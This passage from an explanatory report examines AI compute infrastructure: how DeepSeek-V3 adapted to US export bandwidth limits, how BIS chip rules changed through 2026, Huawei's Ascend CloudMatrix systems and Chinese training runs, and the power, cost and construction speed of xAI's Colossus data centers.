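Sending 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the traffic in the dispatch step. DeepSeek kept the combine step at 16 bits because lower precision reduced accuracy. It also developed a logarithmic format that was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats, but did not use it because converting numbers to and from it could have lengthened the exchange by 50–100%.

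### Did the limit fail?

More than a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared, the US government seems to have concluded that the bandwidth limit did not work. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that BIS thought chips like the H800 could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The 11% estimate for Llama 3 supports that conclusion, even though it assumes that developers do not adapt to the limit. DeepSeek did adapt, by designing a model whose heaviest traffic depended mainly on the network between servers, which the limit had not slowed.

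The limit may be more effective than it first appears. DeepSeek-V3 was a modest training run, and even GPT-4 had taken about six times as much compute. DeepSeek argues that its methods would also hide the communication of larger models, as long as calculation and communication grow in proportion. But a run on 2,048 GPUs is too small to establish whether this works on 16,000 or 100,000. The workarounds also took a lot of engineering and 15% of each chip's processing blocks.

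DeepSeek would have had reason to do some of this even without the export rule. A cluster of H100s would have had the same network between servers, so it would also have helped there to limit the number of servers each token is sent to and to overlap communication with computation. The 8-bit arithmetic would have been just as useful. Avoiding tensor parallelism was the decision most directly due to slow NVLink, but tensor parallelism would have been a doubtful choice for this model anyway.

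Zhao and colleagues report that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They do not say which policies they mean, but the remark suggests that DeepSeek was held back more by the number of chips it could get than by the speed of the links between them.

DeepSeek's quoted price of $5.576 million is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and a rental price also leaves out the cost of buying the machine. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network for 2,048 GPUs costs about $9 million, not including the GPUs. A company starting from nothing therefore could not have built DeepSeek-V3 for $5.6 million. Still, Llama 3 would have cost about $57 million at the same rent, so DeepSeek's run was about ten times cheaper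 than Meta's.

Slow links may be a bigger problem when a model is in use than during training, because every new token needs a dispatch and a combine in nearly every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a 50 GB/s network limits DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With the 900 GB/s links in one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Slow generation affects training too, because developers now often train models on large numbers of answers that the models generate themselves.

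The evidence suggests that the bandwidth limit was a weak obstacle to training. It is much less informative about whether export controls can work in general, because DeepSeek used chips that NVIDIA had been allowed to sell and that kept their full speed for AI arithmetic.

### The revision of October 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth test. Since then, the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, has been enough on its own to restrict a chip. The H800 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so the new rule covered both. DIGITIMES (2023) reported that it also covered the A800.

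BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each, for example, can do as much arithmetic as one that scores 4,800. Export Compliance Daily gives the thresholds for the two groups of chips:

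| | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper group | 4,800 or more | any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower group | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that scores 1,600 now avoids both groups only if its area is more than 500 square millimetres. Large chips are expensive to make, so using many of them in place of one fast chip is less attractive.

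Unlike the H800, NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, but its arithmetic is much slower. Its score of about 2,370 is just under the lower group's threshold of 2,400.

### The rules in 2026

The US government has since allowed sales to China of a much faster chip, the H200. It calculates as fast as the H100, has the same NVLink bandwidth and more memory, and would have exceeded both of the 2022 thresholds. President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case.

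Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Sales must not reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers. Buyers must follow screening procedures, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

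The Chinese government has been as much of an obstacle as the American one. In May 2026, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that approved buyers held back after guidance from Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese chips. NVIDIA did sell $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October, but in November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the United States has never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

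Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. BIS expressed concern about this in 2023, but its guidance was that renting out computing power did not count as an export. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If this is true, DeepSeek still needs the best American chips despite its skill at working around slower hardware.

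A rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026, and that was due to take effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence for chips going to any data center that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. Data centers that share work are counted together. Operators of chips already in place may also need permission. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

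The threshold of 12 million points corresponds to about 750 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to 32 million, so a Chinese company could now rent a similar machine abroad only if its supplier had a licence. But a cluster just below the threshold could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about five months if it worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's.

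## Huawei's Ascend systems: more chips and links in place of faster chips

Huawei has taken the opposite approach to DeepSeek-V3, which ran on fast chips with slow links. It connects large numbers of slower chips so closely that they can work together like the GPUs in one NVIDIA rack. The links work well enough that communication is no longer Huawei's main problem. But slower chips need more electricity and more high-bandwidth memory for the same amount of arithmetic, and Huawei has trouble getting that memory.

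### 384 chips in one scale-up domain

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale-up domain of 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip is a package of two identical dies, or pieces of silicon, with 128 GB of memory in total.

The network is a two-layer tree at full bandwidth, like those described for GPU clusters, but much faster. Each server has eight accelerators, four CPUs and seven switch chips. Each switch chip belongs to a separate network and has one link to each of that network's 16 second-layer switches. A second-layer switch has 48 ports, so it can connect 48 servers, or 384 accelerators. A larger system at full bandwidth would need switches with more ports or a third layer.

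The servers fill 12 racks and the second-layer switches fill another four. Optical links connect the racks. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. A separate, slower network connects one CloudMatrix to another.

Tensor and expert parallelism can therefore extend over many servers. Zuo and colleagues timed the dispatch and combine steps of expert parallelism with 256 participants. Dispatch took 152 microseconds and combine took 149, compared with 194 and 360 on H800s, which had to use the network between servers. Dispatch reached only 54 GB/s per die, about a quarter of the links' rated speed, and they attribute part of the shortfall to their software. Huawei ran these tests itself, and they measured performance when running finished models, not when training them.

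The table compares the CloudMatrix with 72 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the number in a Blackwell rack. The link speeds come from Epoch AI. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the chip specifications used to calculate the other totals.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | 72 B200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s | 2.9×10^17 | 1.6×10^17 | 1.8 |
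| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up links, each direction | 154 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Rated power of the accelerators | 269 kW | 72 kW | 3.7 |
| FLOP/s per watt | 1.1×10^12 | 2.3×10^12 | 0.5 |

Huawei uses more than five times as many chips to get 1.8 times the speed. The power figures cover only the accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 MW, or roughly 550 kW each, which is twice the rated power of each system's accelerators.

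One advantage of slow chips is that they need less data to stay busy. A 910C has to do about 1,900 operations for each byte that arrives over its scale-up links, compared with 2,500 for a B200. On paper, then, the links limit the Ascend chips less than NVLink limits the B200s.

### The larger SuperPoDs

Huawei has announced two much larger systems. Epoch AI lists the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, for the last quarter of 2026 and the Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, for the last quarter of 2027. Only the CloudMatrix 384 was shipping when Epoch AI compiled the list. NVIDIA's largest planned domain for 2028 has 576 GPUs.

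The Ascend 950 chip relies more on its links than the 910C did. Its link speed is 1 TB/s in each direction, up from 0.4 TB/s, but it does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100. The 910C reached three quarters of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because they are easier to make without defects. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

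The Atlas 950 also gives up full bandwidth between all its chips. It joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the whole system. A chip can send 1 TB/s into this network, but data going to a distant chip may meet congestion. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth between the Atlas 950's two halves, a figure that would help show how well the system handles all-to-all traffic.

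In total arithmetic, 8,192 Ascend 950s equal about 470 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, or six and a half racks.

### Training runs described by their engineers

Huawei's engineers have trained several large models on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. By the 6-FLOP rule, the training took 1.1×10^25 FLOP, about half as much as GPT-4.

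*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covers a mixture-of-experts model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters per token. Before training it, the engineers simulated about 10,000 designs to find one that suited the hardware. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their bandwidth, so designs with wider layers generally did better. The engineers also split the all-to-all exchange into two stages, one between servers and one within them, and overlapped both with calculation. Utilization rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips to 30.0% on about 6,000. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further relative gain of 35% on a smaller model.

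The 30% may not be comparable with estimates based on the 6-FLOP rule. At 1.46 million tokens a second, the rule gives about 57×10^12 useful operations per chip per second, or 15% of the peak speed of 376×10^12 that Blablová and Rahman list for the Ascend 910B, the chip in Huawei's simulations. Huawei may have counted more arithmetic per token, for example in attention, or assumed a lower peak speed.

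*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports the most detailed published measurements from a CloudMatrix. The institute's engineers further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on problems such as scheduling and transport planning. With publicly available software, utilization was only 11.67%. Better parallelism and rewritten low-level programs raised it to 34.22%, not far below the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.

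The team also measured how the chips spent their time during one step. Communication took up 52% of the time that the chips' programs were running: 25% for tensor and data parallelism, 19% for the pipeline, and only 7.6% for the all-to-all exchanges between experts. About a quarter of the calculation time went to a form of attention that looks up selected earlier tokens. The chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle during this work because they were waiting for scattered data from memory, a delay that a better network would not fix.

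### Meituan's run on 50,000 chips

In 2026 the Chinese delivency company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it says it trained from scratch without NVIDIA chips. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are used per token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. That comes to 1.0×10^25 FLOP, slightly less than Pangu Ultra. Meituan writes that training took "millions of accelerator-days" and that the loss never rose so far that it had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

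The model card doesn't specify which chips were used or how many. Meituan gave the figure of more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators in a separate statement, reported in TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*.

Outsiders disagree about which chip Meituan used. Cunningham suggests the older Ascend 910B, or something similar, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports a common guess that it was the 910C, which neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed. The 910C has 128 GB, but only 64 GB per die, so it would fit Meituan's statement if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator. Meituan's systems also had up to 48 servers each, the same number as a CloudMatrix. If Meituan used 910Cs and counted dies, 50,000 accelerators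 would be 25,000 chips in about 65 CloudMatrix systems.

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days, assuming the same 30% utilization as Pangu Ultra MoE and allowing for time lost to failures. If 15% is the right utilization to use with the 6-FLOP rule, the run took more than two months. Either is possible, since Meituan has not published the duration, the utilization or the failure rate.

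The evidence about DeepSeek is even weaker. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. In a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that these could plausibly run DeepSeek's models for its users and do much of the training after the initial run, but he finds no proof that DeepSeek-V4's initial training used them.

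### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei also operates Ascend chips at its own data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a campus near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI site. Epoch AI also estimates that the campus has 170 MW of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

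Epoch AI worked this out mainly from satellite images. It counts a building as operational when the structure is complete and the cooling fans are turning, which makes them appear as coloured smears in the images. In May 2026, cars parked in front of one building were further evidence. The number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can use. Epoch AI combines this with company statements and what it knows about which chips were available and how efficient they were.

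On this basis, the first building had opened by June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of 19,000 H100 chips. A second had opened by May 2026 and a third by August.

For example, Epoch AI expects a building that can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators to open in February 2028. About 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied, and an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so the building should add 100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 = 38,000 H100-equivalents. Together with another building due in December 2026, it would bring the site to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

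Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings or whether all the chips work on one training run. Epoch AI thinks the current buildings contain a mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

### Memory, which links cannot replace

The largest obstacle to building more of these systems is the supply of chips, especially high-bandwidth memory. Stacking the memory dies is difficult, and the United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024.

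Using more, slower chips worsens the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, because 910Cs contain twice as much of it as B200s for the same arithmetic speed. The CloudMatrix's 49 TB is useful for running large models, but a training run's speed depends mostly on arithmetic, and B200s with the same total memory would be twice as fast at arithmetic.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

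| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more common memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together, these chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA. Only 240,000 of them use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the stockpile of foreign memory is expected to run out this year. The smuggling figures are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

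Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is growing quickly. The main manufacturer, CXMT, may increase the capacity it devotes to this memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects this to shrink NVIDIA's advantage in usable memory from 73-fold to 11-fold. But over the same period, NVIDIA's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from about 2.7-fold to 9-fold as its chips get faster. The two advantages multiply, so NVIDIA would still produce about 100 times as much computing power in 2028 as Huawei could with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, down from about 200 times in 2026.

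Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it could buy in China, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

### Is it a good trade?

The best argument for Huawei's approach is that electricity is easier for China to obtain than advanced chips and is a small part of the cost. If Meituan did use 25,000 910Cs for 33 days, they would have consumed about 28 GWh at CloudMatrix power levels, which costs about $3 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips would have cost about $650 million at Blablová and Rahman's estimated price. Doubling the electricity bill would therefore give a developer that cannot buy better chips little reason to reject Huawei's.

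Epoch AI also considers Huawei most competitive in system design. The large domain is particularly useful for running mixture-of-experts models, where memory and communication matter more than arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that one NVIDIA GB300 chip produces only about three times as much text per second as an Ascend 950DT. The software may also improve as more Chinese developers use Ascend chips and report problems.

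Huawei's systems compare less favourably in training, where Cunningham estimates the GB300's advantage at eight to ten times. Arithmetic speed matters more in training, and slow or failed chips delay the rest. Matching a cluster of B200s also takes three times as many 910Cs, so training would be interrupted three times as often if both chips failed at the same rate.

The gains from better communication are also limited. Utilization in the Shenzhen team's run was 34%. If perfect links and software raised it to 80%, roughly the most that can be achieved in matrix multiplication on an H100, each chip would do 2.3 times as much useful work. That gain is smaller than the gap between a 910C and a B200, and much smaller than the 17.5-fold gap between an Ascend 950 and a Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach roughly the B200's speed only in late 2028, four years after NVIDIA.

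Large runs on Ascend chips are still feasible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in about 49 days. His range is 33 to 146 days, and he had to guess the amount of training text. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make enough 950DTs in 2026 that 50,000 would be nearly a sixth of them.

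## Colossus: power, cost and speed of construction at one site

Elon Musk's company xAI could buy NVIDIA's fastest chips, but needed power for them sooner than the grid could supply it. So it brought gas turbines to its sites around Memphis, Tennessee, and had its first 100,000 GPUs running there by September 2024. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, is now the largest known AI data center, according to Epoch AI.

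### Two sites in two years

xAI built Colossus 1 in a disused appliance factory and filled it with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies*. By February 2025 it had doubled the number. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, think that about 150,000 of the 200,000 were H100s and the rest H200s, which calculate equally fast. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* adds about 30,000 GB200s, which are 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Together these chips equal about 276,000 H100s, the same figure as in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

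Workers at the Colossus 2 site began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first working cluster to October, less than eight months later. The site's chip counts come from SpaceX's IPO prospectus.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colossus 1** | | | | |
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | – | – |
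| February 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | – | $7 billion (hardware only) |
| June 2026 | about 230,000 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| **Colossus 2** | | | | |
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| November 2026 | – | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | – |
| February 2027 (projected) | – | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

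IT power is the capacity needed for the computing equipment, without cooling. (The name GB200 can also mean a module with two GPUs, but SpaceX's 110,000 must be single GPUs, because the power it reports would be too low for twice as many.)

### The power budget of 100,000 chips

SpaceX gives 210 MW of "compute power" for the first 110,000 GB200s, or 1,909 watts per chip. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers, which also contain CPUs, memory and switches. The ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology* make it possible to work out the rest:

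| | Watts per chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU itself | 1,250 | 125 MW |
| With the rest of the server | 1,909 | 191 MW |
| With other IT equipment (× 1.14) | 2,176 | 218 MW |
| With cooling and power conversion (× 1.4) | 3,047 | 305 MW |

So the GPUs account for only about 40% of the power the site must be able to supply. The least certain factor is the last, which is set for the hottest days, when cooling takes the most power. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for most companies but 1.2 for Google and Amazon, whose cooling is more efficient. At 1.2, the total would be 261 MW.

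By these figures, one 72-GPU rack draws about 137 kW. Racks in other data centers commonly use 10 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone cannot remove the 72-GPU rack's heat from such a small space, so liquid carries it out of the rack, and large fans outside the building release it.

Newer chips each need more power but use less for the same amount of computation. Subtracting the power for the 30,000 GB200s from Epoch AI's power figure for Colossus 1 leaves about 1,400 watts of IT power for each H100 or H200. A GB200 needs about 860 watts per H100-equivalent.

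Published power figures for one site can differ because they cover different parts of the power budget. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had about 830 MW of server power and 946 MW of IT power. Multiplying the IT power by the factor of 1.4 gives a total of about 1.3 GW.

### Turbines first, the grid later

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, as Epoch AI suggests. In September 2025 several stood there without being fully connected, and by mid-October they looked ready. Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, reported in June 2026 that only one of xAI's three data centers in the area drew firm power from the grid. That was presumably Colossus 1. Amazon and Microsoft had relied on the grid for their largest sites.

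A rough calculation shows that xAI was in a hurry because even very expensive power costs less than leaving the servers idle. By Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and network for 946 MW cost about $25 billion. If they are useful for five years, each idle month wastes about $410 million. Electricity to run the site at 70% of its capacity would cost about $70 million a month, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

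Many of the turbines had no permit. In February 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 of them. In March, Mississippi approved 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. But in July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported that regulators' emails showed 59 others without permits. She also notes that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

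The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI had violated federal law. SpaceX still planned to spend $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile turbines. It acknowledged in the filing that court orders or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

SpaceX reportedly agreed in July to remove 69 turbines over the following year, and in November Mississippi's regulators upheld the permit for the 41. Skidmore (2026) reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power company, has now connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk says the connection will provide "almost a gigawatt", but TVA has not confirmed the amount or how much was available immediately.

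The site probably needs both sources. With 1,246 MW of IT power, its total power demand could reach 1.5 to 1.7 GW on a hot day, more than the 41 turbines can supply.

### Why the power swings

Synchronous training makes a site's power consumption fluctuate. GPUs draw close to their full power while they calculate. When they all wait for an all-reduce or a checkpoint, consumption drops across the whole cluster at once, then jumps back seconds later. Meta wrote in its account of Llama 3 that such changes could amount to tens of megawatts.

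If a waiting GPU uses half as much power as a busy one, then by the budget above, 100,000 GPUs would cause power swings of about 60 MW, perhaps once every few seconds. A failure causes a longer drop, which lasts until the run restarts.

Power stations have to match their output to consumption from moment to moment. Generators speed up when consumption suddenly falls and slow down when it suddenly rises, which changes the frequency of the current and can trip protective equipment. A large grid spreads the disturbance over many power stations, but a site that runs on its own turbines has to absorb all of it.

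Operators can use software to reduce the power swings. They can overlap communication with calculation, as DeepSeek did, or give waiting GPUs pointless arithmetic to do, though this wastes electricity. They can also limit how quickly GPUs raise or lower their power, but this slows the work, as it did in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs.

Batteries and capacitors avoid both drawbacks by storing energy during the dips and releasing it during the peaks. They don't need to store much. A 60 MW swing that lasts two seconds is only 33 kWh, slightly more than an American household uses in a day, but the battery has to deliver it in those two seconds. xAI built a battery facility beside Colossus 2 before the first cluster started, and TVA mentioned the site's large batteries when it announced the grid connection.

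### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI assumes a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Every cost in the table above except the $7 billion is the site's power multiplied by this rate. These costs are therefore at least as uncertain as the power estimates, and they can't show whether xAI built more cheaply than its competitors.

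Pilz and colleagues estimated the $7 billion mainly from the number and price of the chips. It equals $35,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the servers and network. Epoch AI's rate gives almost the same total for the 200,000 older GPUs in Colossus 1.

Some evidence suggests that xAI built Colossus 2 cheaply. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing put the construction cost of the site's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar adds that SpaceX could recover the construction cost in under a month, since the AI developer Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

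But the $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. For 430 MW it comes to $1.2 billion, or about $5,300 for each of the 220,000 GPUs, while Epoch AI estimates that the same two clusters cost $18.6 billion. Monthly payments of about $1.2 billion would take 15 months to cover that, before any running costs. If xAI did save three quarters of the usual construction cost, the whole site would be only about a quarter cheaper, because most of the money goes to the chips and the network.

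### How fast the largest machines are growing

Colossus 1 was the largest system in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. To measure growth, they selected 57 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time. The figures below are annual growth rates for these 57 systems.

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× |
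| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

More chips and better chips thus contributed equally. The performance of companies' systems grew 2.7× a year, or 3.0× when Pilz and colleagues counted each chip's fastest number format instead of 16-bit arithmetic. The largest training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches the roughly fourfold annual growth in training compute.

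Epoch AI found faster growth in the record for a single site. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by 3.3× a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown by 2.3× a year, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Performance per watt must therefore have improved by about 1.4× a year, close to Pilz and colleagues' figure.

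The two studies measure different things. Pilz and colleagues follow the ten fastest systems over six years, including government machines, which grew more slowly. Epoch AI follows only the largest site, counts 8-bit arithmetic and starts during the investment boom. Most of the gap disappears when Pilz and colleagues leave out government machines and use the fastest number format, which raises their growth rate from 2.5× to 3.0×. The remaining difference means little, because Epoch AI's trend is based on about ten data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied those points within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3× and 5.1×.

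Epoch AI's list of record-holders, from June 2026, also contains projections:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | Observed |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | Observed |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | Observed |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | Observed |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Observed |
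| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | Observed |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | Observed |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 690,000 | Observed |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | Observed |
| June 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 820,000 | Projected |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | Projected |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2,000,000 | Projected |
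| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3,500,000 | Projected |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 | Projected |

The projections have had mixed success so far. Colossus 2 reached its capacity about two weeks earlier than projected, by Epoch AI's later estimate. New Carlisle did so in October, four months late, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. In the same month, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But the record in late November, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, was almost exactly what the trend fitted in June would predict.

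Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends up to 2025 continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. They consider power the hardest of these to get, and suggest that developers may spread training runs over several sites to get enough.

### Estimating a site from above

Epoch AI estimates the power of most large sites as it did for Huawei's campus at Horinger, from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. This works because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how cooling capacity depends on visible features such as the number and width of the fans. It then calculates:

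IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to a capacity of about 212 MW.

Permits can also show the number and size of backup generators, which operators often choose to match the site's peak power. If a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI prefers to multiply their number by the power each one needs. Otherwise, it infers the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

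SpaceX described the expansion of Colossus 2 to 440,000 GPUs as a plan, so Epoch AI checked whether the site could support it in June 2026. The cooling equipment was enough for about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines for about 900 MW, while the chips would need 946 MW. These figures are close enough to make the expansion plausible, but they do not prove that every chip was installed and running. Skidmore notes that it remains unclear how much of the company's capacity in the Memphis area is in operation.

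Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, the range is about 710 to 1,400 MW. Compared with other evidence, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it should do somewhat worse on unfamiliar sites. Mistaking one type of cooling for another once led to an estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an impossible figure for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

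A site's power is easier to estimate than its mix of chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Huawei's site at Wuhu held a different mix of chips than it had assumed, and cut its estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 MW.

Outsiders can check only part of Epoch AI's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

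Small errors can also change the ranking. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 was ahead with 1,246 MW. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity throughout, because its chips do about 50% more arithmetic per watt.

### One site is not one training run

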